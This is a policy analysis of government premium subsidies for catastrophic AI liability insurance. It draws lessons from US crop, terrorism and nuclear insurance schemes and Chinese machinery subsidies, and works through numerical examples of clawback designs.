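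A tiny reduction in the chance of a disaster could justify the subsidy. Suppose a disaster would cost society $100 billion. Cutting its yearly chance from 1% to 0.97% would be worth $30 million a year, as much as the subsidy on the $2 billion policy. But if moral hazard raised the chance to 1.03%, the public would lose another $30 million a year on top of the subsidy. Nobody could measure such a small change in the chance of so rare an event, so the argument has to rely on experience elsewhere.

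Some of that experience is encouraging. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. He also credits car insurers with funding crash tests. In his 2026 essay he reports that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Other changes in industry may explain part of the fall. In each case insurers had many accidents to learn from and could find out fairly quickly which precautions worked.

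Trout thinks catastrophes can make insurers work even harder, because an insurer that waits for claims to teach it about the risk may be ruined by the first one. He lists several conditions that make prevention more likely:

- The customers are a few large companies that can supply good information.
- The policy limits are high.
- The insurer specialises in the risk or is a mutual.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that insurers cannot easily reduce claims by hiring lawyers instead of engineers.

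Frontier developers are the right kind of customer, but the other conditions are mostly missing: specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million, the insurers that sell them compete with one another, and the law is unsettled. A subsidy would raise uptake without changing these conditions, so it could produce more insurance but very little inspection. This may be why Trout prefers a mandate that would also reshape the market.

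### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is now a market worth billions of dollars a year, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) argue that it largely failed to make its customers safer. According to CSIS's summary of their study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks. Trout also cites their finding that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. This reduced what clients owed but left them less able to prevent the next attack.

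If AI insurance developed the same way, a premium subsidy would pay for more of a product that does little for safety. It could even reduce safety, because when the state pays most of the premium, an insurer has less to gain by offering discounts for good safeguards and more to gain by not questioning developers closely.

CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked the means to see inside their clients' systems, did not share data and never agreed on standards that auditors could check. It proposes building all of this for AI from the start, with licensed independent organisations to verify safety claims. This may well be the right lesson, but it is a reason to spend public money on inspection before premiums, because two decades of growing demand for cyber insurance did not produce the missing tools.

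Trout is more optimistic. He says that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their clients' systems continuously and to insist on protections such as multi-factor authentication. AI systems are also fairly cheap to test by attacking them, whereas nobody can test a nuclear plant by causing an accident. These are good reasons to think insurers could learn to inspect AI developers. But much of the progress in cyber insurance came after years of claims, and an insurer of catastrophes could not wait for those.

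He also argues that insurance could help even if insurers could not tell careful developers from careless ones, because premiums would still rise with the scale of a developer's activities and discourage reckless growth. But a premium subsidy weakens this effect, since the developer no longer pays the full increase.

### Paying the company that creates the risk

A subsidy also looks unfair. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation schemes can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. It finds little academic support for schemes that the state underwrites in full, except where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. The related economic objection is that companies will do more of a risky activity if the state pays part of its cost.

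Whether a subsidy leads the developer to expand depends on its size. In the $500 billion example, a 90% subsidy at the fair premium leaves the developer's expected costs at $100 million a year, the same as without insurance, so it has no reason to expand. Only a larger subsidy would give it one. But taxpayers now pay $900 million a year for victims' losses, which the developer would have paid under a fee or a mandate.

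The subsidy doesn't make the developer more careful either. Uninsured shareholders reject the $80 million precaution that would halve the chance of disaster, because it saves them only $50 million a year. With full insurance, the precaution cuts the fair premium by $500 million, but the state receives 90% of that saving, so the developer still saves only $50 million. The same thing happens whenever a percentage subsidy is just large enough to persuade the developer to buy and the premium is proportional to the risk.

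Conditions on the cover can change the result. If the insurer sells only to developers that take the precaution, the premium falls to $500 million, of which the developer would pay $50 million. With the $80 million precaution, its costs come to $130 million, $30 million more than if it stayed uninsured. The state would have to cover that $30 million as well as the other $450 million of the premium, so it would pay $480 million in total. This is far less than $900 million, and the disaster is half as likely.

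But the state could get the same precaution by paying the developer $30 million a year and buying no insurance, though victims would have less compensation if the disaster happened. The additional $450 million would buy the extra compensation, and it would help prevent disasters only if insurers found precautions that officials and developers would otherwise miss. The claim that insurers would find them has the weakest evidence of any part of the case.

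Defenders of a subsidy can still reply that taxpayers are already exposed. If the government would rescue victims or the developer anyway, some of the $480 million replaces money it would have spent later, and the government gets safety conditions in return. This is a good argument for promising help in advance, with conditions attached. It doesn't show that the state should pay the premium, because a compulsory fee could carry the same conditions and raise money.

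### Would a market form anyway?

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law, think worries about whether AI is insurable are exaggerated or unwarranted. According to CSIS's account of their May 2026 argument, existing policies already pay some AI claims, and a dedicated AI insurance market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. If they are right, a subsidy would mostly pay for cover that developers would have bought anyway.

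Insurers have kept introducing products. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell from January 2027. The policy will cover small and medium-sized American businesses when their AI agents exceed their authority, leak data or produce unsafe results.

This supports Abraham and Sharkey on everyday AI losses, but a policy for small businesses is poor evidence about catastrophes. In the study reported by Homeland Security Newswire, Martin Eling argues that insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but will find it much harder to cover failures that hit many organisations at once or extreme events with little history. The market Abraham and Sharkey expect could therefore develop without covering the disasters a subsidy is meant to address.

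Their comparison with cyber insurance also fits Schwarcz and Wolff's account. A market can form without public money and still do little to reduce harm. Anyone who wants a subsidy because insurers might act as inspectors would need to consider how the market works as well as whether it exists.

### What governments have done since October 2026

No government appears to have adopted or proposed premium support for catastrophic AI liability between October and mid-November 2026. According to an October report in the Hindustan Times, some industry officials want the American government to provide a liability backstop, which would be a different kind of help from premium support. According to Mondaq, the competing AI bills in Congress were unlikely to advance soon.

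The Trump administration has concentrated on liability. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts told her that the law might not be strong enough and that few precedents show whether a developer or its customer should pay for what an AI agent does.

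A month later the administration softened its approach. An unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) said the president's AI task force had advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, to encourage companies to report critical incidents. As reported, the advice concerns action by regulators and does not limit what victims can claim in court. If the incident reports reach insurers, they could provide some of the data insurers lack.

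China has gone further in using insurance to support its AI industry. According to CSIS, four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 that made AI a priority for specialised insurance, with a national system of risk reserves and three pilot regions. The guidelines aim to speed up the use of new technology. The AI insurance policies that CSIS describes cover infringements of intellectual property, likeness and reputation rights. Local authorities in the pilot regions may be helping companies pay premiums for such policies without attracting notice abroad.

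## What do existing subsidised schemes show?

Governments have tried most forms of support that people now propose for AI. The US government pays part of farmers' crop insurance premiums and reinsures terrorism cover without charging upfront. It also requires nuclear reactor owners to buy insurance and then pay for one another's accidents. China pays up to 80% of the premium for insuring newly developed machinery.

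### Crop insurance in the United States

The US federal government has insured crops since 1938 but began subsidising premiums on a large scale only in 1980. Private companies now sell the policies. The government sets the premiums, pays part of each one, covers much of the companies' running costs and shares their losses. A 75% policy pays out if the farmer's yield (or, in most policies today, revenue) falls below 75% of its usual level.

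The 1980 US crop insurance law paid up to 30% of the premium. Congress hoped that insurance would replace emergency aid, but in 1988 farmers insured only about a quarter of the eligible land. After that year's drought, Congress passed another aid package and required many of the recipients to buy insurance for 1989.

| Year | What had changed | Insured land (million acres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Subsidies of up to 30% since 1980 | 56 |
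| 1989 | A drought, and compulsory cover for many aid recipients | 102 |
| 1991 | That requirement had lapsed | 82 |
| 1994 | Last year before the reform took effect | 100 |
| 1995 | An almost free basic policy, compulsory for other farm support | 220 |
| 1997 | Basic policy still almost free, requirement relaxed | 182 |
| 2000 | Temporary premium discounts | 206 |
| 2002 | Permanently higher subsidies | 215 |

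Insured land nearly doubled in 1989 although the subsidy rates had not changed. The drought must have frightened some farmers into buying, so the requirement can't explain the whole increase.

The 1994 reform offered farmers a basic policy for a fee of $50 per crop, with the government paying the whole premium. The policy covered losses beyond half the usual yield, at 60% of the expected price, so a farmer who lost the whole crop recovered about 30% of its value. At the same time, the reform required farmers to hold at least this policy to receive price support and certain federal loans. Insured land more than doubled in a year.

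Congress relaxed the condition in 1996, letting farmers decline insurance and keep their other support if they gave up any claim to emergency crop aid. The basic policy cost no more than before, yet by 1997 farmers had withdrawn 38 million acres, almost a third of the 1995 gain. That is a rough minimum for the condition's effect. Price may not explain all of the other two thirds, because some farmers may have kept their land insured out of habit or to preserve their right to emergency aid.

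The 2000 reform is a better test of how price affects demand, because it raised subsidies without adding a new condition. The government's share of the premium rose from about 42% to 59% for a 65% policy, and from about 24% to 55% for a 75% policy. Insured land grew by only 4% between 2000 and 2002, but Congress had already granted temporary discounts in 1999 and 2000. Between 1998, before those discounts began, and 2002, insured land grew by 18%.

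In *An Empirical Analysis of the Demand for Multiple Peril Crop Insurance*, Barry Goodwin (1993) compared Iowa counties that faced different premiums for insuring maize. He found that a 10% higher price reduced insured land by about 3% and total cover by about 7%. Erik O'Donoghue (2014), an economist at the Department of Agriculture, studied later subsidy increases in *The Effects of Premium Subsidies on Demand for Crop Insurance*. He found that farmers responded mostly by buying better cover for land they already insured, and much less by insuring more land.

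This pattern makes each newly insured acre expensive for the government. Suppose farmers insure 200 million acres at a full premium of $10 an acre, and the government raises its share from 42% to 59%. The farmer's price falls from $5.80 to $4.10, or 29%. On Goodwin's estimate, insured land grows by about 9%, or 18 million acres. The government pays an extra $1.70 on each acre already insured ($340 million in total) and $5.90 on each new acre ($106 million). That comes to about $25 for every additional acre, two and a half times the full premium. This figure doesn't count the value of the better cover that existing customers buy.

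Farmers' reluctance is surprising because the terms are generous. The law requires officials to set total premiums roughly equal to expected claims, so a farmer who pays 40% of the premium can expect about $2.50 back for every dollar. The premium subsidies cost roughly $12 billion in 2022, and in July 2025 Congress raised most of the subsidy rates again, by three to five percentage points.

The programme has not ended emergency aid either. Congress set aside $10 billion for farmers' disaster losses in 2021 and about $21 billion more in December 2024. Anyone who expects subsidised AI insurance to make taxpayer-funded rescues unnecessary needs to explain why it would succeed when this programme, with far higher uptake, has not.

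The evidence on whether insurance reduces care is mixed. *Crop Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Agricultural Chemical Use* (Smith and Goodwin, 1996) found that insured wheat farmers in Kansas spent about $4 an acre less on fertiliser and other chemicals. Horowitz and Lichtenberg (1993) found the opposite among Midwestern maize farmers, who used 19% more nitrogen when insured. Both results could be true, because fertiliser raises the average harvest but can also increase the loss in a bad year. A farmer who worries less about bad years might therefore use more or less of it, depending on the crop and the climate.

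Subsidies also affect how much farmers plant. *Effects of Crop Insurance Premium Subsidies on Crop Acreage* (Jisang Yu, Aaron Smith and Daniel Sumner, 2018) estimates that a 10% rise in a crop's subsidy increases the land planted with that crop by 0.43%. The effect is small, but it is evidence that people do more of a risky activity when the state pays part of the cost of insuring it.

Crop insurers have decades of harvest records and more than a million policies, and they pay claims every year. They cover the farmer's own crop rather than harm to other people.

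### Terrorism insurance in the United States

Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies and charged nothing extra for it. Reinsurers withdrew after the attacks, and insurers began to exclude it. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and promises that the Treasury will share very large losses.

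Insurers pay nothing in advance for that promise. Under current law, which runs to the end of 2027, the Treasury contributes only if an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first covers its own losses up to 20% of the premiums it earned in the relevant lines of business the year before, and the Treasury then pays 80% of the rest. The scheme does not cover insured losses above $100 billion in a year.

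Suppose an attack causes $6 billion of insured losses, all at one insurer that earned $5 billion in eligible premiums the year before. The insurer pays the first $1 billion, its retention. The Treasury pays 80% of the remaining $5 billion, or $4 billion, so the insurer bears $2 billion in total.

The Treasury must then recover its money, and the rule for this has three steps.

1. Officials work out how much of a year's losses the whole industry ought to bear. This is the recent average of all insurers' retentions added together. Take it to be $50 billion.
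2. They subtract the losses that insurers actually bore. Here that leaves $48 billion. The Treasury must recover its payments up to this amount, so it must recover all $4 billion.
3. It collects 140% of that sum, or $5.6 billion, through surcharges on commercial insurance policies across the country. For an attack in 2026 it would have to finish by the end of September 2029.

The government recovers the $4 billion from the policyholders of every participating insurer, including businesses that declined terrorism cover, rather than from the insurer that received it. If the industry's retentions total $50 billion and equal 20% of premiums, those premiums are $250 billion a year. Recovering the $5.6 billion over three years would add about 0.75% to each bill, which few businesses would notice.

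Taxpayers get all their money back after a moderate attack, but they have no guarantee of recovering most of it after a much larger one. Suppose insured losses reach $100 billion and the insurers involved have combined retentions of $30 billion. The Treasury pays $56 billion and the insurers bear $44 billion. Because the insurers' share is $6 billion below the $50 billion industry threshold, the Treasury must recover $6 billion, plus the 40% uplift. It may try to recover the other $50 billion but does not have to.

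The share of the broker Marsh's American clients buying terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to 49% in 2004 and 58% in 2005. It has stayed near 60% for most of the time since, and Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found a similar rate, 59%, in their 2007 data. Schernberg's report for the Geneva Association, *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (2026), compares 14 public-private schemes and counts the American terrorism scheme among the successes because it restored cover after private insurers had withdrawn.

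Federal help became less generous while uptake was rising. The retention, which is the loss an insurer bears before federal help begins, was 7% of its premiums in 2003, 15% in 2005 and 20% from 2007. The federal share of losses above the retention later fell from 90% to 80%. So the size of the subsidy cannot explain the growth in uptake. More likely, the promise of federal help persuaded insurers to return to the market, prices fell as they returned, and every buyer received a quote because insurers had to offer cover.

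In its first two decades the programme paid no claims, because the government had not certified any attack as an act of terrorism under the law. Its cost is therefore the risk that the Treasury has carried without charge. Nobody has had to put a price on that risk, and the later surcharge doesn't do so either, because policyholders pay the same percentage for a warehouse in Iowa as for an office tower in Manhattan.

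Free reinsurance could make insurers careless about where they sell. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2011) tested this in *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance*. They found that insurers spread their terrorism business less widely than their ordinary property business, and interpreted this as a sign of moral hazard. The finding is suggestive, but demand for terrorism cover is concentrated in a few big cities, which could produce some of the same pattern.

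In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and colleagues (2004) tracked share prices through 13 events leading up to the law's passage. Prices mostly fell in the industries that the law was supposed to help, such as construction and transport. The effect on insurers was at best neutral, because they lost the freedom to refuse terrorism cover. Brown and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that investors had expected a more generous government rescue without the law. If so, promising support in advance can save the state money even when it charges nothing for the promise.

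In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani (2005) argue that a subsidy that leads building owners to spend less on guards could do little harm to society as a whole, because guarding one building may send the attacker next door. That reasoning applies poorly to AI accidents, because an accident doesn't move to a competitor when one developer repairs a faulty safeguard.

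### Nuclear liability in the United States

When the Price-Anderson Act passed in 1957, the market for nuclear insurance was much like today's market for insurance against AI catastrophes. American commercial reactors had had no serious accidents because the industry had barely started. Private insurers together offered $60 million of cover for each site, an exceptional sum at the time, and the government promised another $500 million above that. The law capped claims at the combined $560 million.

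Reactor owners gradually took over the government's layer of cover. Since 1975 the law has made every owner promise to contribute after an accident at any reactor, initially $5 million per reactor. By 1982 there were 80 reactors, which could raise $400 million, and private insurers had increased their cover to $160 million. Together these made $560 million, so the government's indemnity for these plants ended.

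The amounts are larger now:

- Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more than that, the owners pay up to $158 million for each reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors this raises about $15 billion. (The $13 billion that Trout and colleagues give is close to the total before regulators raised the contribution in 2023.)
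- A surcharge of 5% can add roughly $750 million, mainly for legal costs.

The owners owe nothing above that amount. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but not to pay any particular amount. Because the owners would pay in instalments, the full $15 billion would take more than six years to arrive unless the government advanced the money.

The law makes cover compulsory, so all owners have it. They have never had to pay into the shared layer. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the largest so far, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone for the Fukushima accident would reach 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, which was more than four times what the American system could raise.

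Whether the cap is a subsidy, and how large, depends on accidents that have not happened. The public spends nothing in an ordinary year, but without the cap an owner would have to insure against larger claims or risk its assets. Economists have tried to estimate what the cap is worth to owners.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy from the premiums that private insurers charged. They used those premiums to infer how likely accidents of different sizes were, then extrapolated to losses that nobody insures. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, kept the general approach but corrected the calculation, and their estimate was about a tenth as large. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated an even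 smaller subsidy and thought it too small to affect decisions about building reactors.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor each year | If applied to 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million | $2.1 billion |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | $220 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million | $57 million |

The figures are in the dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of a gap this wide. What separates them is mostly the treatment of the worst accidents. The value of the cap to an owner is

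chance of an accident that exceeds the cap × average damage above the cap.

Suppose an accident that exceeded the cap would cause an average of $100 billion in damage above it. The annual subsidy per reactor would be $100,000 if the yearly chance of such an accident is one in a million, and $10 million if it is one in ten thousand. A few decades of safe operation can't show which probability is closer to the truth. The source of the estimate also matters, because a probability inferred from an insurer's premium includes the insurer's loading, while an engineer's estimate of the accident rate does not.

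The evidence that insurance has made the insured more careful is stronger for nuclear power than for the other schemes. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides all the liability cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations. A separate mutual covers the utilities' own property and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives were dismissed as a result.

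Shared payments give owners a reason to support this. If each of the other 94 reactors had a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of an accident that used up the fund, an owner would face nearly a 1% yearly chance of paying $158 million for an accident at someone else's reactor. That averages about $1.5 million a year, enough to fund some inspections. But a federal regulator also oversees the reactors and can close them, and no closely comparable country lacks the insurance, so nobody can say how much of the industry's safety is due to its insurers.

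Capping liability could make companies less careful. Trout replies that a company's liability is always limited in practice by what it can pay, so a cap set well above that amount barely reduces its incentive to take care. He suggests that for AI, raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would discourage activity without making developers more careful. The American nuclear cap may not be well above what reactor owners can pay, since the stock market has valued Constellation, the largest owner, at several times the $15.5 billion that insurers and owners would pay together.

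CSIS points out that officials can easily establish that a nuclear accident has occurred and who is responsible, because reactors are in known locations and an accident happens in one place. The losses from a faulty AI model, by contrast, could be scattered and could arise through software that several other companies had adapted.

### Premium subsidies for new machinery in China

China's scheme resembles the AI proposal in that it subsidises insurance for products too new to have a claims record. Factories hesitate to buy the first machine of its kind because it may fail, so the government subsidises the manufacturer's insurance and the buyer can expect compensation if it fails.

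Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, dates the announcement to February 2015. Under the original pilot rules, the central government paid 80% of the premium for up to three years, excluding any part of the premium above 3% of the machine's value. The insurance covered defects in the machine and the manufacturer's liability for harm the machine caused. For a machine worth 100 million yuan (about $14 million), the largest eligible premium was 3 million yuan a year, of which the state paid 2.4 million and the manufacturer 0.6 million.

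The government replaced these rules in 2024. A notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) describes the current ones. The state still pays up to 80% of the premium. The manufacturer and the insurer negotiate the price, taking into account how mature the technology is and what earlier claims have cost. The industry ministry gives each approved product a five-year budget, based on a share of the product's value, instead of setting a fixed ceiling on the premium rate.

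A capped subsidy budget gives the manufacturer some reason to bargain over premiums. Suppose the budget is 5 million yuan and the subsidy covers 80% of the premium. A manufacturer that pays 3 million a year in premiums collects 2.4 million a year and uses up the budget early in the third year. If it negotiates the premium down to 1.25 million, it collects 1 million a year and the budget lasts all five years. Without the cap, it would have less reason to bargain because it would pay only a fifth of any price increase.

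The rules are also meant to prevent the state from paying for sham transactions. The machine must go to a genuine final user, and the manufacturer cannot buy it from itself. Officials check for deals between related companies and for premium rates that differ from those the insurer has filed with the regulator. A company that cheats cannot apply for the ministry's programmes for three years. Under the 2024 rules from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) and two other bodies, insurers should aim for a small profit and review their prices regularly, and public money must be recovered after fraud. An AI subsidy would need similar checks if developers could pay premiums to insurers they own.

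Within these limits, manufacturers decide which risks to insure, how many machines to cover and for how long, according to CNFIN (2024), a Chinese financial news service. The list of eligible equipment has 14 categories, from power stations and ships to farm machinery and medical devices.

There is little evidence of results. Yan (阎) and Qiu (邱) (2026), in *2025科技保险发展分析报告*, a review of technology insurance from a Beijing research institute, describe four companies that used the scheme or a sister scheme for new materials. Two made chip-making equipment, one made a light-sensitive chemical for the chip industry, and one made specialised gases. Yan and Qiu say that insurance helped all four get their products into customers' factories. They give no totals for money spent or policies sold, and they don't compare these products with similar ones that went without the subsidy. Without that comparison,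 it is hard to tell whether the insurance made a difference, because some products in a scheme for promising technology will succeed anyway.

It could make firms more or less careful. Manufacturers of complete machines have to report faults and performance back to their suppliers, which should help improve the next version. But manufacturers also have to stop holding deposits from suppliers whose parts carry quality insurance, and the notice encourages them to agree the same terms with their own customers. A deposit means the supplier stands to lose money if its part fails, and replacing it with a subsidised policy removes most of that risk.

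Local governments also subsidise premiums, and the scheme closest to the AI case is run by Shanghai's municipal government (上海市人民政府). It pays half the premium for liability insurance on clinical trials and on new drugs and medical devices, up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) a policy, compared with $30 million a year in the AI example. Another Shanghai programme pays half the premium for insurance that guarantees technology companies' loans. A company that later cancels its policy must return the subsidy, according to the city science commission's (上海市科学技术委员会) *关于开展科技贷款保费补贴工作的通知* (2026).

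Some authorities pay the whole premium. Yan and Qiu report that a district of Suzhou did this for 35 companies' cyber insurance, which provided 10.5 million yuan of cover in total, or 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) per company. Uptake under such a programme is no evidence of what companies would pay. In Fujian province, officials use data they already hold to list the companies due a subsidy, so nobody has to apply. The province's science department did this in April (福建省科学技术厅, 2026). This is a cheap way to deal with inertia over claiming the subsidy, but companies still have to buy the insurance first.

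China's national guidelines of March 2026 on sci-tech insurance, which made AI a priority, contain 20 measures in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026). The accounts by Xinhua, CSIS, and Yan and Qiu do not mention a new national premium subsidy among the measures.

CSIS also reports that technology-insurance premiums in China grew by about 44% in 2025, against 7.4% for insurance as a whole. The guidelines cannot have caused this growth, because it came before them. The figure also covers a broad category. Yan and Qiu found that the leading insurers' premiums for covering the technical risks themselves, such as failed research, had only reached something on the order of 100 million yuan ($14 million). They expect the state to keep supporting that kind of cover, but think subsidies could now shrink for cyber,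 intellectual property and commercial space insurance, where the market has matured.

### A few rich buyers and no past losses

The farmers' response to price is a poor guide to what developers would do. With a 60% subsidy, a farmer pays 40 cents for a dollar of expected claims that he would otherwise bear himself. The developer facing a possible $500 billion disaster would still refuse with the same subsidy, even if the full premium were fair, because it would pay $400 million a year to save its shareholders $100 million. The crop figures are more relevant to losses a developer could survive, though the farm programme mostly paid for better cover for existing customers.

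Making insurance a condition of something else had large effects where governments did it. Farmers insured when other support depended on it, and reactor owners insure because they can't operate otherwise. A government could, for example, require catastrophe cover from any developer that wants federal contracts. There are only five to eight frontier developers, so officials could check them all. But farmers dropped out when it meant giving up only something they valued less, and a developer with over $100 billion in the bank might give up a government contract in the same way. Requiring cover also doesn't ensure that insurers will offer it. The markets for terrorism and nuclear cover worked only after the government promised to pay for losses above the private layer.

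Recovering public money afterwards is much harder with so few buyers. The terrorism programme can collect $5.6 billion from a market with $250 billion a year in premiums. If five developers each paid $50 million a year for catastrophe cover, the same $5.6 billion would equal more than 22 years of their combined premiums. Developers could pay from their profits instead, as reactor owners would. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion nuclear fund. The richest could afford that, unless the disaster had also ruined the industry's business.

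The nuclear record also doesn't suggest that private insurers will take over once they have had time to learn. They offered $60 million per site in 1957, worth about $670 million in today's money, and they offer $500 million now. Insurers have not raised the real amount they will pay for a single accident in nearly seventy years, despite a good safety record and having their own inspectors in the plants. The extra money came from the reactor owners because their number grew from a handful to 80, and nobody expects there to be that many frontier AI developers.

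Such support also tends to last. Congress passed the terrorism programme as a three-year measure and has extended it four times. In 2024 it extended the nuclear law to 2065. Private money did replace the government's nuclear indemnity, but at a point the law had already fixed. Schernberg reports a political backlash when the American flood insurance programme, which is deep in debt, tried to bring its prices closer to the risk. She recommends charging by risk and giving targeted, visible subsidies to those who cannot afford the premiums. By that standard, the largest AI developers would be odd candidates for help, since few companies can better afford a premium.

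## How would a subsidy with a partial clawback work?

With a partial clawback, the state would subsidise the premium now and later recover some of the money, for instance from companies that prosper. This partly answers the complaint that the largest developers can afford their own premiums. No published proposal for AI appears to work out such a scheme, so the design analysed here is hypothetical, but governments have collected such repayments from aircraft makers and industrial research companies.

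### From eligibility to expiry

The state would first have to decide which developers and policies qualify. It could set a computing threshold for developers, as Trout does for his government fee. A policy should cover the harms that ordinary insurance leaves out, and someone outside the developer's corporate group should bear the risk.

Officials might also require developers to remain fully liable. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government shouldn't give AI companies the liability exemption he said they wanted (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). If a subsidised developer won such an exemption, taxpayers would be paying for cover against claims victims could no longer bring.

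The insurer would then set a price that reflects the developer's risk, but a percentage subsidy shrinks the price difference between safer and riskier developers. If one developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster and another has 1.5%, the $2 billion policy costs them $25 million and $75 million at 2.5 times the fair premium. If the state pays 60%, they pay $10 million and $30 million, so the saving from being safer falls from $50 million to $20 million. A flat subsidy of $15 million each would keep the full $50 million difference. But it would cover only a fifth of the riskier developer's premium, and that developer's potential victims most need the cover.

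The contract would also list safety conditions that an inspector can check, and state when the developer must repay, how much, and which companies in its group owe the money.

Finally, the subsidy needs an end date. Trout would have his own scheme either expire on a set date or make companies take on more of the risk over time. A premium subsidy could fall over five years from 60% of the premium to 48%, 36%, 24% and 12%. On a $50 million annual premium, the state would pay $90 million in total, rather than the $150 million it would pay at a constant 60%. The state's right to collect repayments would have to outlast the subsidy.

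### What the repayment is worth

In the invented example, the state pays $30 million of one year's $50 million premium. The developer must return half of that after five years if its revenue has passed a set threshold, which has an 80% chance of happening. The expected repayment is

0.8 × $15 million = $12 million.

Money that arrives in five years is worth less than money today. If the government discounts it at 4% a year, the repayment is worth

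$12 million ÷ 1.04^5 = $9.9 million.

The net subsidy is therefore $20.1 million, or about 40% of the premium instead of 60%. A developer that could earn more by investing the money in its business would discount the repayment more heavily.

| Who is valuing the repayment | Discount rate | Value today | Net subsidy | Share of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 4% | $9.9 million | $20.1 million | 40% |
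| A developer | 15% | $6.0 million | $24.0 million | 48% |
| A developer very short of cash | 40% | $2.2 million | $27.8 million | 56% |

This gap is the main financial argument for a clawback over a smaller subsidy. To give a developer that discounts at 15% the same benefit without any repayment, the state would have to pay $24.0 million, $3.9 million more than the subsidy with a clawback costs. If the developer discounted at 4%, as the state does, the subsidy with a clawback would be equivalent to an ordinary subsidy of $20.1 million but would require more administration.

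The state could aim to break even. It would need $45.6 million from a successful developer for each $30 million it had paid, since 80% of $45.6 million, discounted at 4% a year, is worth $30 million today. For the developer with a 15% discount rate, that repayment costs $18.1 million in today's money, so it would still save about 24% of its premium.

The apparent gain probably isn't free. Investors demand a 15% return from an AI company largely because it may do badly, particularly when many of their other investments do too. Taxpayers would be taking the same risk, but a government that discounts at 4% leaves the cost of that risk out of its accounts. If officials also discounted at 15%, the net cost of the original scheme would be 48% of the premium.

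The 80% chance of repayment is also a guess. If the true chance is 50%, the repayment is worth $6.2 million to the government and the net subsidy is again about 48%. Developers that privately doubt their prospects would find the offer most attractive. Developers may also succeed or fail together. With five in the scheme, the government could recover at most $75 million for each year of subsidy. If a single boom or slump determined whether all five repaid, it would have an 80% chance of collecting the full $75 million and a 20% chance of collecting nothing.

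### Repayment on commercial success

A subsidy that the developer repays only if it succeeds resembles a contingent loan. Britain has funded new aircraft and engines this way. The minister Alan Johnson described this "launch investment" to Parliament as a way to share risk and revenue (Hansard, 2000). The government helps pay for a design and expects its money back with a real return, usually through levies on sales.

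Johnson gave the totals the following year, in Hansard (2001). In the ten financial years to 1999–2000, the government awarded £999 million and received £915 million. Some of the receipts may have come from aircraft and engines the government had funded earlier, and the newer projects had more to repay, so the totals don't show how much of the decade's spending it recovered. Johnson expected a substantial real return on the decade's investments, but outsiders could not check this because the terms of each contract were confidential. The figures are good evidence that a government can collect large sums through levies, but much weaker evidence that it makes a profit.

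A levy on sales is easier to apply to an aircraft than to an AI model. Officials can count the aircraft a company sells, and a successful design stays on sale for decades. Developers replace their models quickly and sell subscriptions that include several at once, so a levy on one named model would end when the developer retired it. The contract would have to base repayments on the whole company's revenue. Launch investment pays for the product whose sales repay it, whereas an insurance premium creates no revenue. A developer's revenue therefore shows that it can afford to repay, but not that the subsidy was effective.

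A single threshold also gives developers a reason to delay sales. If $15 million falls due once revenue reaches $10 billion, a developer just below that figure could avoid the charge that year by pushing a sale into the next. The state could instead charge 0.1% of revenue above $10 billion until it had collected the $15 million. A developer that passed the threshold by $100 million would then owe $100,000.

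The government could also require some repayment regardless of the outcome. For the Airbus A320, a minister said in Hansard (1986) that £50 million would be repaid on a fixed schedule and £200 million through a levy on sales. If the AI developer also owed one-fifth unconditionally, it would repay $3 million in any case and another $12 million if it succeeded. This would raise the present value of the expected repayment from $9.9 million to $10.4 million, and the state would recover some money from a developer that survived but fell short of its investors' expectations.

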